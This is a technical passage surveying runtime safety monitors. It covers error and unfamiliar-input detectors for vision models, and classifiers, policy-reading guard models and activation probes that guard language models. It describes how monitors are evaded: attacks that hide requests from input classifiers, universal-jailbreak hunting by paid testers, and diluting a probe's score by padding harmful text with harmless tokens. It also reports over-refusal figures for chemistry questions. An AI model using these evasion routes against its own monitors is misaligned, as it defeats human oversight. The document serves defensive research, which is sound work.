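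An unfamiliar-input detector compares each new input with the training data. One common design is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress the training images into fewer numbers and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy raises an alarm. The autoencoder requires no access to the protected model. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so an image that is hard for the autoencoder may be easy for the protected model. Other detectors run the protected model on the new input and measure how far the resulting activations are from those of the nearest training images.

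Developers can measure how often such a detector flags familiar data, but its miss rate is harder to establish. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences* explains that tests can rank detectors but can't establish how many unfamiliar inputs they will catch in use, because no dataset represents everything unfamiliar. Any statistical guarantee must specify which data it covers.

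Dario and colleagues' last-layer monitor is a simple activation-pattern check. It groups the activations recorded on the training images and stores each neuron's lowest and highest value within each group. These ranges define one box per group, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new input's activations fall outside every box.

Developers should leave out the training images that the model gets wrong, because these stretch the boxes and leaving them out takes almost no effort. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used an image classifier that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. In tests across 54 combinations of datasets and networks, leaving out such images raised the average share of errors caught slightly, from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

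The boxes give little indication of why an input is suspect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to make the check easier to interpret. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation as things to monitor at run time, and they address the last of these. They broke the activations of a landing network down into 512 recurring features, some of which respond to runway edges and threshold markings. Their monitor checks for about 34 of these features. Finding one can only increase the monitor's confidence, so it rejects an image that activates none of them.

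This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, but on an easy task, because the bad examples were crops with all four corners of the runway outside the picture. The result shows that the monitor can recognise when the runway is out of view. It is little evidence that the monitor can detect errors when the runway is visible and the network misplaces its corners.

Error predictors address that case directly, because they learn from examples of the protected model's mistakes. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained an object detector on driving images, froze it, and ran it on labelled images it had not trained on. They marked each image as an error if the detector missed at least one vehicle or person, then trained a small network to predict this mark from the activations of several of the detector's layers. *TRIM* (2026) does something similar with activations from successive laser scans. It also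 describes a variant that predicts misses in a later scan, which would give a fallback more time to act.

Keser and Knoll tested a monitor that reads a detector's internals, and its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across two detectors and two driving datasets. A predictor that used only the detector's confidence scores reached 0.70 to 0.85, so access to the internals helped, but on one dataset it raised the AUROC by less than 0.02. The monitor missed between 3% and 21% of the detectors' errors. It missed 21% in the test where its AUROC was highest, while a simpler monitor that read only the last layer missed 6% in the same test.

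The lowest miss rate, 3.1%, is less impressive because the monitor must also have flagged at least 26% of the good images. Keser and Knoll report no false-positive rate, but this minimum follows from the AUROC in that test, which was only 0.716. If the monitor flags a share f of the good images while catching 96.9% of the errors, the area under the curve must be at least 0.969 × (1 − f), because lowering the threshold further can only catch more errors. Since the area is 0.716, 1 − f can be at most 0.716 / 0.969, or about 0.74.

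Ferreira and colleagues contrast separate monitors like these with models that learn to answer and to reject doubtful inputs in a single training run. Joint training can improve performance on a specific task, but any change to the monitor requires retraining the whole model.

### From degraded images to risk labels

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step method for training an error predictor that reads only the model's input, not its activations. The example model is a network that recognises speed signs in 32-by-32-pixel images and classifies 98% of clear images correctly.

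The developers first list what could degrade the images in use and express each effect as a calculation. Vardal and colleagues chose haze and blur. Haze of strength ε replaces each pixel value x with

(1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze. At ε = 0.4, the difference between any two pixels shrinks by 40%, so the digits on the sign stand out less. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

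Next they apply every combination of effects to a set of clear images. Five levels of haze and five of blur gave 25 versions of the 4,110-image set, or 102,750 images in total. They then run the protected model on each version and record its accuracy.

Each version receives a risk label based on that accuracy and on what the vehicle can tolerate. Vardal and colleagues assumed that the car could drive normally if the accuracy was at least 70%, and at a limited top speed if it was between 40% and 70%. Below 40%, it would have to stop or hand over to a person. Fifteen of the 25 versions were accurate enough for normal driving, seven were accurate enough only for driving at limited speed, and three were below 40%.

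The developers then divide the labelled images into training and test sets, train the monitor to predict the label from the image alone, and test it. In use, the monitor receives the same camera images as the protected model and runs in parallel with it. It needs no access to the model's internals, but its labels describe only one model, so a different sign classifier would need new labels.

The finished monitor assigned the correct risk level to 92% of the test images. A monitor that always output "drive normally" would have scored 60%, since 15 of the 25 versions had that label. The 92% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the random split could put different versions of the same photograph in the training and test sets.

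The 92% does not measure how many classification errors the monitor catches, because all 4,110 images in a version share one label, whether or not the classifier read each one correctly. If the classifier is 75% accurate on a version labelled "drive normally", a quarter of that version's images carry the label even though the classifier misread them. The monitor therefore learns to recognise bad conditions, which is useful for deciding how fast to drive, but not individual mistakes. Vardal and colleagues suggest that a system with a continuous stream of images could reduce false alarms by waiting for several high-risk images before issuing a warning.

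### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also not the same as detecting individual mistakes. Guérin and colleagues define a model's *scope* as the inputs it handles correctly, and argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same standard. A model can handle some inputs unlike its training data and fail on others that resemble it, as two images from Guérin and colleagues' tests show.

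A detector of unfamiliar inputs and a detector of classifier errors should sometimes treat the same image differently. In one example, the classifier mislabels an ordinary photograph of a frog. The photograph comes from the same source as the training images, so an unfamiliar-input detector should not flag it, and the error goes through. In another, a photograph of a cat is brightened so strongly that the classifier's accuracy on such images falls from 94% to 38%, but the classifier still recognises this cat. An unfamiliar-input detector should flag the image, but an error detector should let it pass.

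It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. With milder brightening, the classifier was still right 80% of the time, and we can't tell from the images whether they count as unfamiliar. It is much clearer whether an answer is wrong, at least for a classifier and once someone has labelled the image.

Guérin and colleagues then tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. They could simulate one because they knew which dataset each test image came from. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, every alarm was correct, since the classifier could not give a right answer. But in most of these tests the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and all the missed errors were on ordinary images. The detector did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones.

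Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that to test a monitor, developers may only need to check whether it flags artificially altered data, which is easier than measuring the protected model's accuracy on all plausible inputs. But a monitor could pass that test perfectly and still miss every error the model makes on ordinary images.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared the two approaches in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, using a detector that finds people in photographs. Their error predictor compares the detector's activations with those of a general-purpose vision network and learns which mismatches accompany a missed person. They set each monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms, then measured the share of people the detector found in the images the monitor accepted. Without a monitor, the share was 64.3%. Three monitors that used the detector's activations to flag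 unfamiliar inputs raised it only to 65–66%, while the error predictor raised it to 84.5%.

The error predictor's advantage over the unfamiliar-input detectors almost disappeared on unfamiliar material such as cartoons, paintings and photographs taken in bad weather, where it averaged 34.2% and the best of those detectors averaged 32.8%. On sketches, two of those detectors did better than the error predictor. The error predictor had learned from the perception model's mistakes on ordinary photographs, and that knowledge carried over only partly.

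### Three monitors on a landing approach

The April 2026 study by Dario and colleagues allows a comparison of three runway monitors on one task: an operating-condition check, an unfamiliar-input detector and an activation-pattern check. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, after removing the 36% of the original training images that lay outside the intended approach cone. The test images showed 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported an extra one, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

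The unfamiliar-input detector measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It raised an alarm if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published results.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
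| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Last-layer activations | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Position and activations | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected a random fifth of the images would catch about a fifth of the errors. The position check and the image-property check did hardly better than random rejection. Only the last-layer monitor rejected errors clearly more often than good images. All three together caught almost half the errors, largely because they rejected 41% of all images, and the detector was only slightly more reliable on the images they accepted than on the full set. The position check may still be worth having, since an aircraft outside the approach cone should not be using the detector, but this test gives little reason to expect it to find the detector's mistakes.

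In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two types of blur, each at three strengths. They left out the position check because degrading an image does not change where the aircraft is. The detector's error rate rose to between 24% and 82%.

The image-property check now rejected every image in five of the 15 conditions, which removed all the errors but also every correct detection. One of these conditions was ordinary blur at middle strength, where the detector was still right on 58% of the images. Dario and colleagues argue that rejecting everything may be acceptable if such conditions are rare. Like the sign monitor, the check responds mainly to bad conditions.

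The last-layer monitor did worse than random under heavy noise, catching only 6% of the errors while rejecting 46% of the good images. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the model is sensitive to whatever disturbs the model. Another possible reason is that the monitor checks values attached to each detected runway, so it may have nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely. They therefore recommend screening each image first and applying the activation monitor only to images that pass.

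That order works only if the first check detects the problem. At the middle strength of frosted-glass blur, the detector's error rate almost doubled to 39%, but the image-property check rejected only 19% of the images, the same share as with clear ones. The last-layer monitor didn't compensate, because two different monitors can miss the same problem. Among the images that both accepted, the detector was wrong 41% of the time, slightly more often than with no monitor.

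## Separate classifiers that read a language model's inputs and outputs

A language model's inputs and outputs are text, so an external classifier, usually a second language model, can read them and judge the content directly instead of relying on indirect signs of trouble, as perception monitors mostly must. Developers often train the classifier for one narrow decision, such as whether a text helps someone make a chemical weapon, and it can be much smaller than the model it protects.

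### What each classifier reads

An *input classifier* reads the user's message, usually with the conversation before it, and can stop a request before the protected model writes anything. However, it has to predict what the answer would contain, so it may block a request that the model would have refused anyway or allow a harmless-looking request that leads to a dangerous answer.

An *output classifier* reads only the answer. Suppose the protected model writes, "Yes, you can take both with your evening meal." That is fine if the user asked about two vitamins, but dangerous if they asked about two medicines that interact badly. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases because the names of the pills are in the question.

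An *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Anthropic. It first checks the question alone, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens (words or parts of words) while the protected model is still generating it.

Many guard models judge only a complete prompt or response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) calls these post-hoc safeguards. When one checks answers, the system must either hold back the whole answer or let the user read it unchecked. A *streaming* classifier can stop an answer partway through, but only after the user has seen the beginning. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's first system of this kind on about 10,000 answers to attack prompts, cutting each one off where the output classifier would have stopped it.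 In 117 cases, the part already visible was harmful. The system failed to block another 3.3% of the answers at all.

Text-level monitors move easily from one protected model to another because all the models take in and produce text. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing how the larger model was trained. Some guard models can also be attached at different points. *SingGuard* (2026) presents one that can judge the question, the answer or the pair through the same interface.

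As with any monitor, a classifier's error rates still have to be measured again after it is moved to a different model. They probably change least for an input classifier, since users ask much the same questions whichever model answers them.

### Training from written rules

Harmful conversations are rare and hard to collect, so Sharma and colleagues had language models write most of the training examples. They began with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories included acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones included explaining common medicines and high-school chemistry.

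A model without safety training then wrote requests covering these categories, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals, which would have trained the classifier incorrectly. The researchers created more examples by translating the remaining ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and they added ordinary harmless text. Finally, they trained one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

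Sharma and colleagues put some harmful activities, such as creating counterfeit money, on the allowed list because this classifier's only task is to detect help with chemical weapons. The protected model's own safety training or another monitor has to handle counterfeiting. In this method, "harmless" means only that the classifier's rules don't prohibit the content, so a low false-positive rate is no evidence that everything the classifier lets through is safe.

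Training on harmless examples generated from the allowed list improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by more than 40%, because the researchers set the threshold to keep false positives below a fixed limit. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions lower scores can use a lower threshold, so it catches more of the harmful ones.

Classifiers trained from a model that had already received safety training did worse than those trained from the raw pretrained model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because safety training instills a notion of harm that conflicts with the written rules. For example, a model trained to treat all talk of explosives as harmful will be harder to train on a rule that covers only chemical weapons.

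The output classifier also has to learn when to stop an answer. After each token it produces a score pₜ, its estimate that the complete answer will be harmful. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the system stops at the second token, even though the score would have fallen again. The score that decides the outcome is therefore the highest one so far. Training on that score alone is unstable because only one position in the text affects each update. The researchers instead trained on the mixture

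(1 − ω)pₜ + ω max(p₁, …, pₜ),

where ω rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The classifier thus began by learning from every position and ended by learning the decision it would make in use.

The finished system blocked more than 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The system used 23.7% more compute. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

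That small increase is an average over all users, most of whom were not asking about chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of a sample of chemistry conversations and flagged 26% of a set of difficult chemistry problems. A university chemistry department would therefore find this monitor much more obstructive than the average user would.

Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack a prototype. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes this result weaker evidence for the finished system. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software. The classifier had triggered correctly, but the system delivered up to 128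 more tokens afterwards.

### Comparing the exchange classifier with the earlier design

Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that hid a harmful request from the input classifier, and others that produced answers that looked harmless without the question. They replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which needed no special training. They made it by giving their standard input classifier the answer to read as well.

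Paid testers then attacked both designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when one attack worked on more than five of eight test questions. An attack worked on a question if the answer scored at least half as high for harmful detail as an unguarded model's answer. The table also includes a two-stage version they built afterwards. "Earlier design" here means their rebuilt version of the input and output classifiers, so its refusal rate differs from the 0.38% above.

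| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities, and it refused fewer production requests. It used 50% more compute because a larger model read the answers. Attacks that worked on all eight questions also became harder to find. Testers found four against the earlier design, reporting an average of 27 hours of work, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

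These counts are small. If both designs were equally vulnerable and the 15 discoveries were independent, there would still be a 25% chance of two or fewer being made against the exchange classifier, because it received only about a quarter of the queries. The cascade also consists of exchange classifiers, and combining its results with the single classifier's lowers the chance of so few discoveries to about 8%. However, Cunningham and colleagues had changed half the test questions and the rewards by the time they tested the cascade.

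The designs also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the earlier one and Claude Opus 4 for the later ones. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this to matter much, because the earlier research suggested that security depends mainly on the classifier. There is a clear reason why the exchange classifier should do better, and the results favour it, but they don't establish that it is twice as secure.

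### A cascade of two classifiers

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so running the most accurate classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a *cascade*, a classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues used a first-stage model that was about a third of the size of the second and took about a third of the compute to run. It passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

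The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check, not a refusal. The researchers therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. The second stage uses a better classifier to decide whether to refuse, but it sees only the exchanges the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 98 of 100 harmful exchanges, the second never sees the other two. If the second stage then catches 95% of the 98, the cascade catches about 93 of the original 100.

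If the second stage costs one unit per exchange, the first costs about a third of a unit. The average cost of the cascade is then

⅓ + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The first stage accounts for 77% of this because it reads every exchange, even though it uses less compute per exchange than the second stage. Sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would therefore save little. A first stage that used much less compute would save more, and the production system that followed uses a probe for this purpose.

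The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues had also updated the models and made the software more efficient, and the new second-stage classifier alone used three times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the simple calculation above suggests.

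Testers found vulnerabilities in the cascade at the same rate as in the single exchange classifier, so the saving did not visibly weaken security. None of their attacks got the model to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The rate in the table covers only what bounty hunters found, and a more determined attacker may do better.

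### Guard models that read a policy at run time

To change what a Constitutional Classifier blocks, developers have to edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that many other guard models, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, also learn a fixed list of harm categories during training. But the company whose language model pays invoices may need a rule that isn't on any such list, such as "Do not give a supplier's bank details to anyone outside the finance department."

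OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two guard models that take such rules as input. Each request contains a written policy and the text to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a label. If the company later decides that auditors may also see the bank details, it adds an exception to the policy in its next request. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, changing the rules takes hours instead of weeks.

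*OwlSight* (2026) compared monitors of both kinds. It could write each of its criteria into gpt-oss-safeguard's instructions, but it had to use Qwen3Guard's general "unsafe" verdict for every criterion.

Some guard models allow a more limited choice. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system where each request can specify which harm categories to check and what threshold to use. The company could switch off a category it doesn't need or make the monitor stricter for one department, without retraining or restarting anything. This may not help with the bank-details rule, which is not a general category of harm.

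With gpt-oss-safeguard, operators can edit the policy's definitions, exceptions and list of rules. Clearer wording can help the model apply the policy, but editing the text can't otherwise improve its ability to do so. The policy also becomes a security-critical file, because anyone who can change it can disable the monitor without changing the model's weights. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that receives the policy in its system instruction and the conversation in a separate region marked as untrusted. This separation should make it harder for text in the conversation to pass as a rule, but it may not prevent it, because the guard model still reads both.

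### Does the verdict follow the policy?

A guard model that accepts a policy may still rely on what it learned in training. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, which made the correct verdict "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%.

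Of the four models Li, Zhao and Xiao tested, DynaGuard had the highest accuracy with the rules in their original order, almost 82%. Its accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points when they shuffled the rules without changing their meaning. High accuracy on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an operator can change the monitor by editing its policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao were developing a competing guard model, but others can easily repeat the check. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar check for images, in which the policy changes but the image doesn't, and a model gets credit only if it is right under both policies.

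Real policies also contain exceptions and conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested how these affect 15 models, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each. The models had to name exactly the rules that each conversation broke. When every rule stood alone, the best model, GPT-5.5, did this correctly in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies were also rewritten in invented terms so that the models couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

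These scores understate how well the models would work as simple alarms. A model that finds two of three violated rules scores nothing for that conversation, even though it would have been right to raise an alarm. The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% is more informative, because it suggests that an exception added to a policy may not have the effect its writer intended.

OpenAI's own test is also all-or-nothing. It gives gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if the model's labels are correct for every policy. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the models OpenAI trained them from. If the test used ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% on each policy. On two public moderation datasets, this training produced a smaller gain of 2.5 to 4.2 points in F1, a score that combines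 the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models with general-purpose models on posts from the social network Bluesky. People judged 2.7% of a random sample of posts to be unsafe. Llama Guard reached an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its prompt. The general-purpose model that Llama Guard is based on reached 0.44 with the same policy. Changing the policy in the prompt improved Llama Guard's score but didn't undo the effect of its training on a fixed list of categories.

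Another guard model, Shieldstral, was trained to follow different policies. It caught 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged 34% of all posts, while its general-purpose counterpart caught 88% and flagged about 10%. An operator who takes a guard model into a new setting should therefore compare it with a general-purpose model given the same policy. The test doesn't measure how well either guard model checks conversations with chatbots, the task both were built for.

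Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a policy that only listed labels roughly halved the share of posts that the general-purpose models flagged and raised their F1 by up to 25%. Most of the flags that disappeared were presumably false positives, since the models had been flagging far more posts than people did.

### Accuracy and cost compared with training

When the rules are stable and there are enough examples, a trained classifier can still be more accurate. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues found that, within one system, classifiers trained from a small model caught more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less than a larger model given written instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading approach when developers have too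 few examples, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or a well-explained label matters more than speed.

OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules not in the policy it received. A reviewer can use the reasoning to find a likely misunderstanding, but should check it against the actual policy.

A longer policy slows classification relatively little. In the Bluesky study, one general-purpose model processed about 61 posts a minute with only the labels and about 49 with the full policy. Replacing the detailed rules with example posts cut the rate to about 10 a minute without improving the results.

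Written reasoning takes much more computation, because the guard model has to generate it token by token for every text. Li, Zhao and Xiao built a guard model that replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps, and it ran about 11 times faster than a model of the same size that reasons in words. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with two modes, one that gives a quick verdict and one that first explains how the policy applies. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with only 0.3 billion parameters that doesn't generate text. It reads descriptions of the categories together with the text, scores every category in a single pass, and comes close to the accuracy of guard models many times its size.

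OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning in some recent launches, according to Maginative. To limit this, it uses a cascade in which small, fast classifiers select the content that its internal policy-reading model examines. In some cases that model also runs while the user is already reading the answer. This avoids a delay and still lets OpenAI intervene in the rest of the conversation, but the user may read content before the model flags it.

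## Probes that read the model's internal activations

In the cascade of two external classifiers, the first stage used most of the computation because it ran a separate network on every conversation. The protected model also processes every conversation, and its activations contain much of the information a classifier needs. A probe uses these activations instead of processing the text again.

### From activations to a score

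A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand activations. Call one such list x. A *linear probe* has a weight for each activation and one further number, b. It multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, or w·x + b for short.

The sum z can take any value, whereas a probability p must lie between 0 and 1. The probe therefore treats z as the logarithm of the odds that the text is harmful:

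log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

which engineers write as σ(w·x + b). The function σ is the *sigmoid*, and z is the *logit*. If a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 with b = −1, the logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score about 0.82.

To train a probe, developers run labelled texts through the protected model, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels. The probe's weights are specific to that model's activations, so the probe can become less accurate when the model changes.

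Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. A probe that reads d activations from each of L layers therefore takes 2Ld operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* works this out for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, to which it ascribes 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations.

A separate language model needs about two operations per token for each of its parameters, so a small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. This comparison leaves out the operations needed to compute the activations, because the protected model has to perform them anyway.

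A probe also adds little delay. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes ran in under a millisecond, in parallel with the protected model on the same machine, while generating text typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. A separate classifier that checks answers lags by at least one pass through its own network, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

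A probe needs access to the model's activations while the model is running. A company that runs a model on its own hardware can arrange this. If a company automates its invoices with a model it rents through a text interface, it can put an external classifier around the model but depends on the provider to attach a probe.

A probe that takes little compute can still be inaccurate, and each probe needs a threshold suited to the texts it will be used on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

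### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe produces a score at every token, but the system needs one decision about the whole text. The simplest way to get one is to take the mean. Suppose a harmful request is 20 tokens long and scores 0.9 at each of them, while harmless tokens score 0.05. The request on its own has a mean of 0.9. If a user places it in a document with 1,980 harmless tokens, the mean becomes

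(20 × 0.9 + 1,980 × 0.05) / 2,000 ≈ 0.06,

which is barely above the 0.05 of a harmless document. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor misses the request.

The table compares the mean with other ways of combining the same scores. In the middle column, the text is harmless but one token scores 0.9.

| Method | All 2,000 tokens harmless | One stray high score | 20 harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
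| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Moving average, then its highest value | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Highest mean of any 10 neighbouring tokens | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Attention, with harmful tokens weighted 50 times | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Taking the maximum score catches the harmful passage in a document of any length, but a single stray token sets off a false alarm. A moving average reduces this problem. After each token, the version in the table adds half the new score to half the previous average, and the final score is the highest value the average reaches. One stray token raises the final score only to 0.48, but two harmful tokens in a row raise it to 0.69.

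Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a probe on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, then varied only how they combined its scores in use. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which used about 0.6% of the protected model's compute. With the moving average, it performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9%. They also retrained just the last layer of a copy of the protected model, reusing all the computation before it. This came close to the performance of a separate classifier that used 25% of the protected model's compute, while using about 4% by an illustrative estimate.

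An *attention probe* learns how much each token should count. It has a second set of weights, q, and gives token j a weight of e^(q·xⱼ). Its output is the weighted average

Σ e^(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σ e^(q·xⱼ),

where v·xⱼ is the token's own score. The table assumes that the probe weights each high-scoring token 50 times as heavily as a harmless one. This raises the score of the 2,000-token document to 0.34, but in a document of 20,000 tokens the same passage would score only 0.09. Attention therefore slows the dilution without stopping it, and a probe trained on short texts may never learn weights large enough for long ones.

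A probe that uses attention can also run with little memory and compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probe can store just two numbers for each set of attention weights: the average so far and the logarithm of the total weight. It updates both when a new token arrives, without revisiting earlier ones.

Some probes read only the last token, whose activations can draw on all the text before it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared methods on texts about companies' environmental, social and governance practices. Reading the last token worked best for the environmental task, while taking the maximum over all tokens worked best for the social and governance tasks. Scoring every token also shows where in a text the high scores occur, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours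 in Large Language Models* (2026) displays as heat maps.

### Training a probe to stop an answer partway

To stop an answer partway through, a monitor has to score it while the protected model is still writing, but the training labels apply to complete exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training labels that paragraph as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's score for it towards 0.5.

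Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The first is smoothing, which averages the probe's 16 most recent logits at each position. A single high logit then has little effect, whereas a harmful passage usually produces many in a row. When running the trained probe, they replace this mean with a moving average, which requires storing one number instead of 16.

The other change determines how much each position matters in training. The usual penalty at a position is −log p if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. Instead of averaging these penalties equally, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues weight position t by

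wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed logit, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the highest logits dominate. This is a *softmax-weighted loss*. They set τ to 1.

Take an exchange with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998.

| Label of the exchange | Penalties at the three positions | Equal average | Softmax-weighted average |
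|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.02, 4.02, 0.05 | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.02, 0.02, 3.05 | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The probe scores the opening as harmless and raises its score later. If the exchange is harmful, this is correct, and the weighted loss hardly penalises the low scores at the opening, whereas equal averaging would penalise them heavily. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have stopped the answer, and the weighted loss penalises it about three times as much as equal averaging would.

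Sharma and colleagues used a mixture for the same purpose in their output classifier, but by the end of training it used only the highest score. The softmax-weighted loss can learn from several high-scoring positions at once, and it gave better results for the probe.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from paid attackers whose material they had not used in training. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did worse with fewer layers, without smoothing, or without the softmax weighting. Of the training variants, the one with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting did worst.

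This probe caught more attacks than the external classifier used as the first stage of the earlier cascade. It nearly matched the larger second-stage classifier, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is not visible at the shared threshold on general conversations.

### Anthropic's production system

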